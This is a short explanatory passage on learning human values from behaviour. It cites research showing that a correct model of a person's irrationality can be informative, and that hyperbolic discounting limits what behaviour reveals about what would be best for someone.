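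Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that a system with the correct model of a person's irrationality can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In the donut walk, for example, someone who went straight to the café would have revealed nothing about temptation. But Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2024 that when people discount the future hyperbolically, even complete knowledge of their behavior generally doesn't reveal enough about their values to work out what would be best for them. A system designed to help Sam would need other evidence, such as what he says while drinking or whether he would pay to have the wine out of the house, and a defensible way to interpret it.
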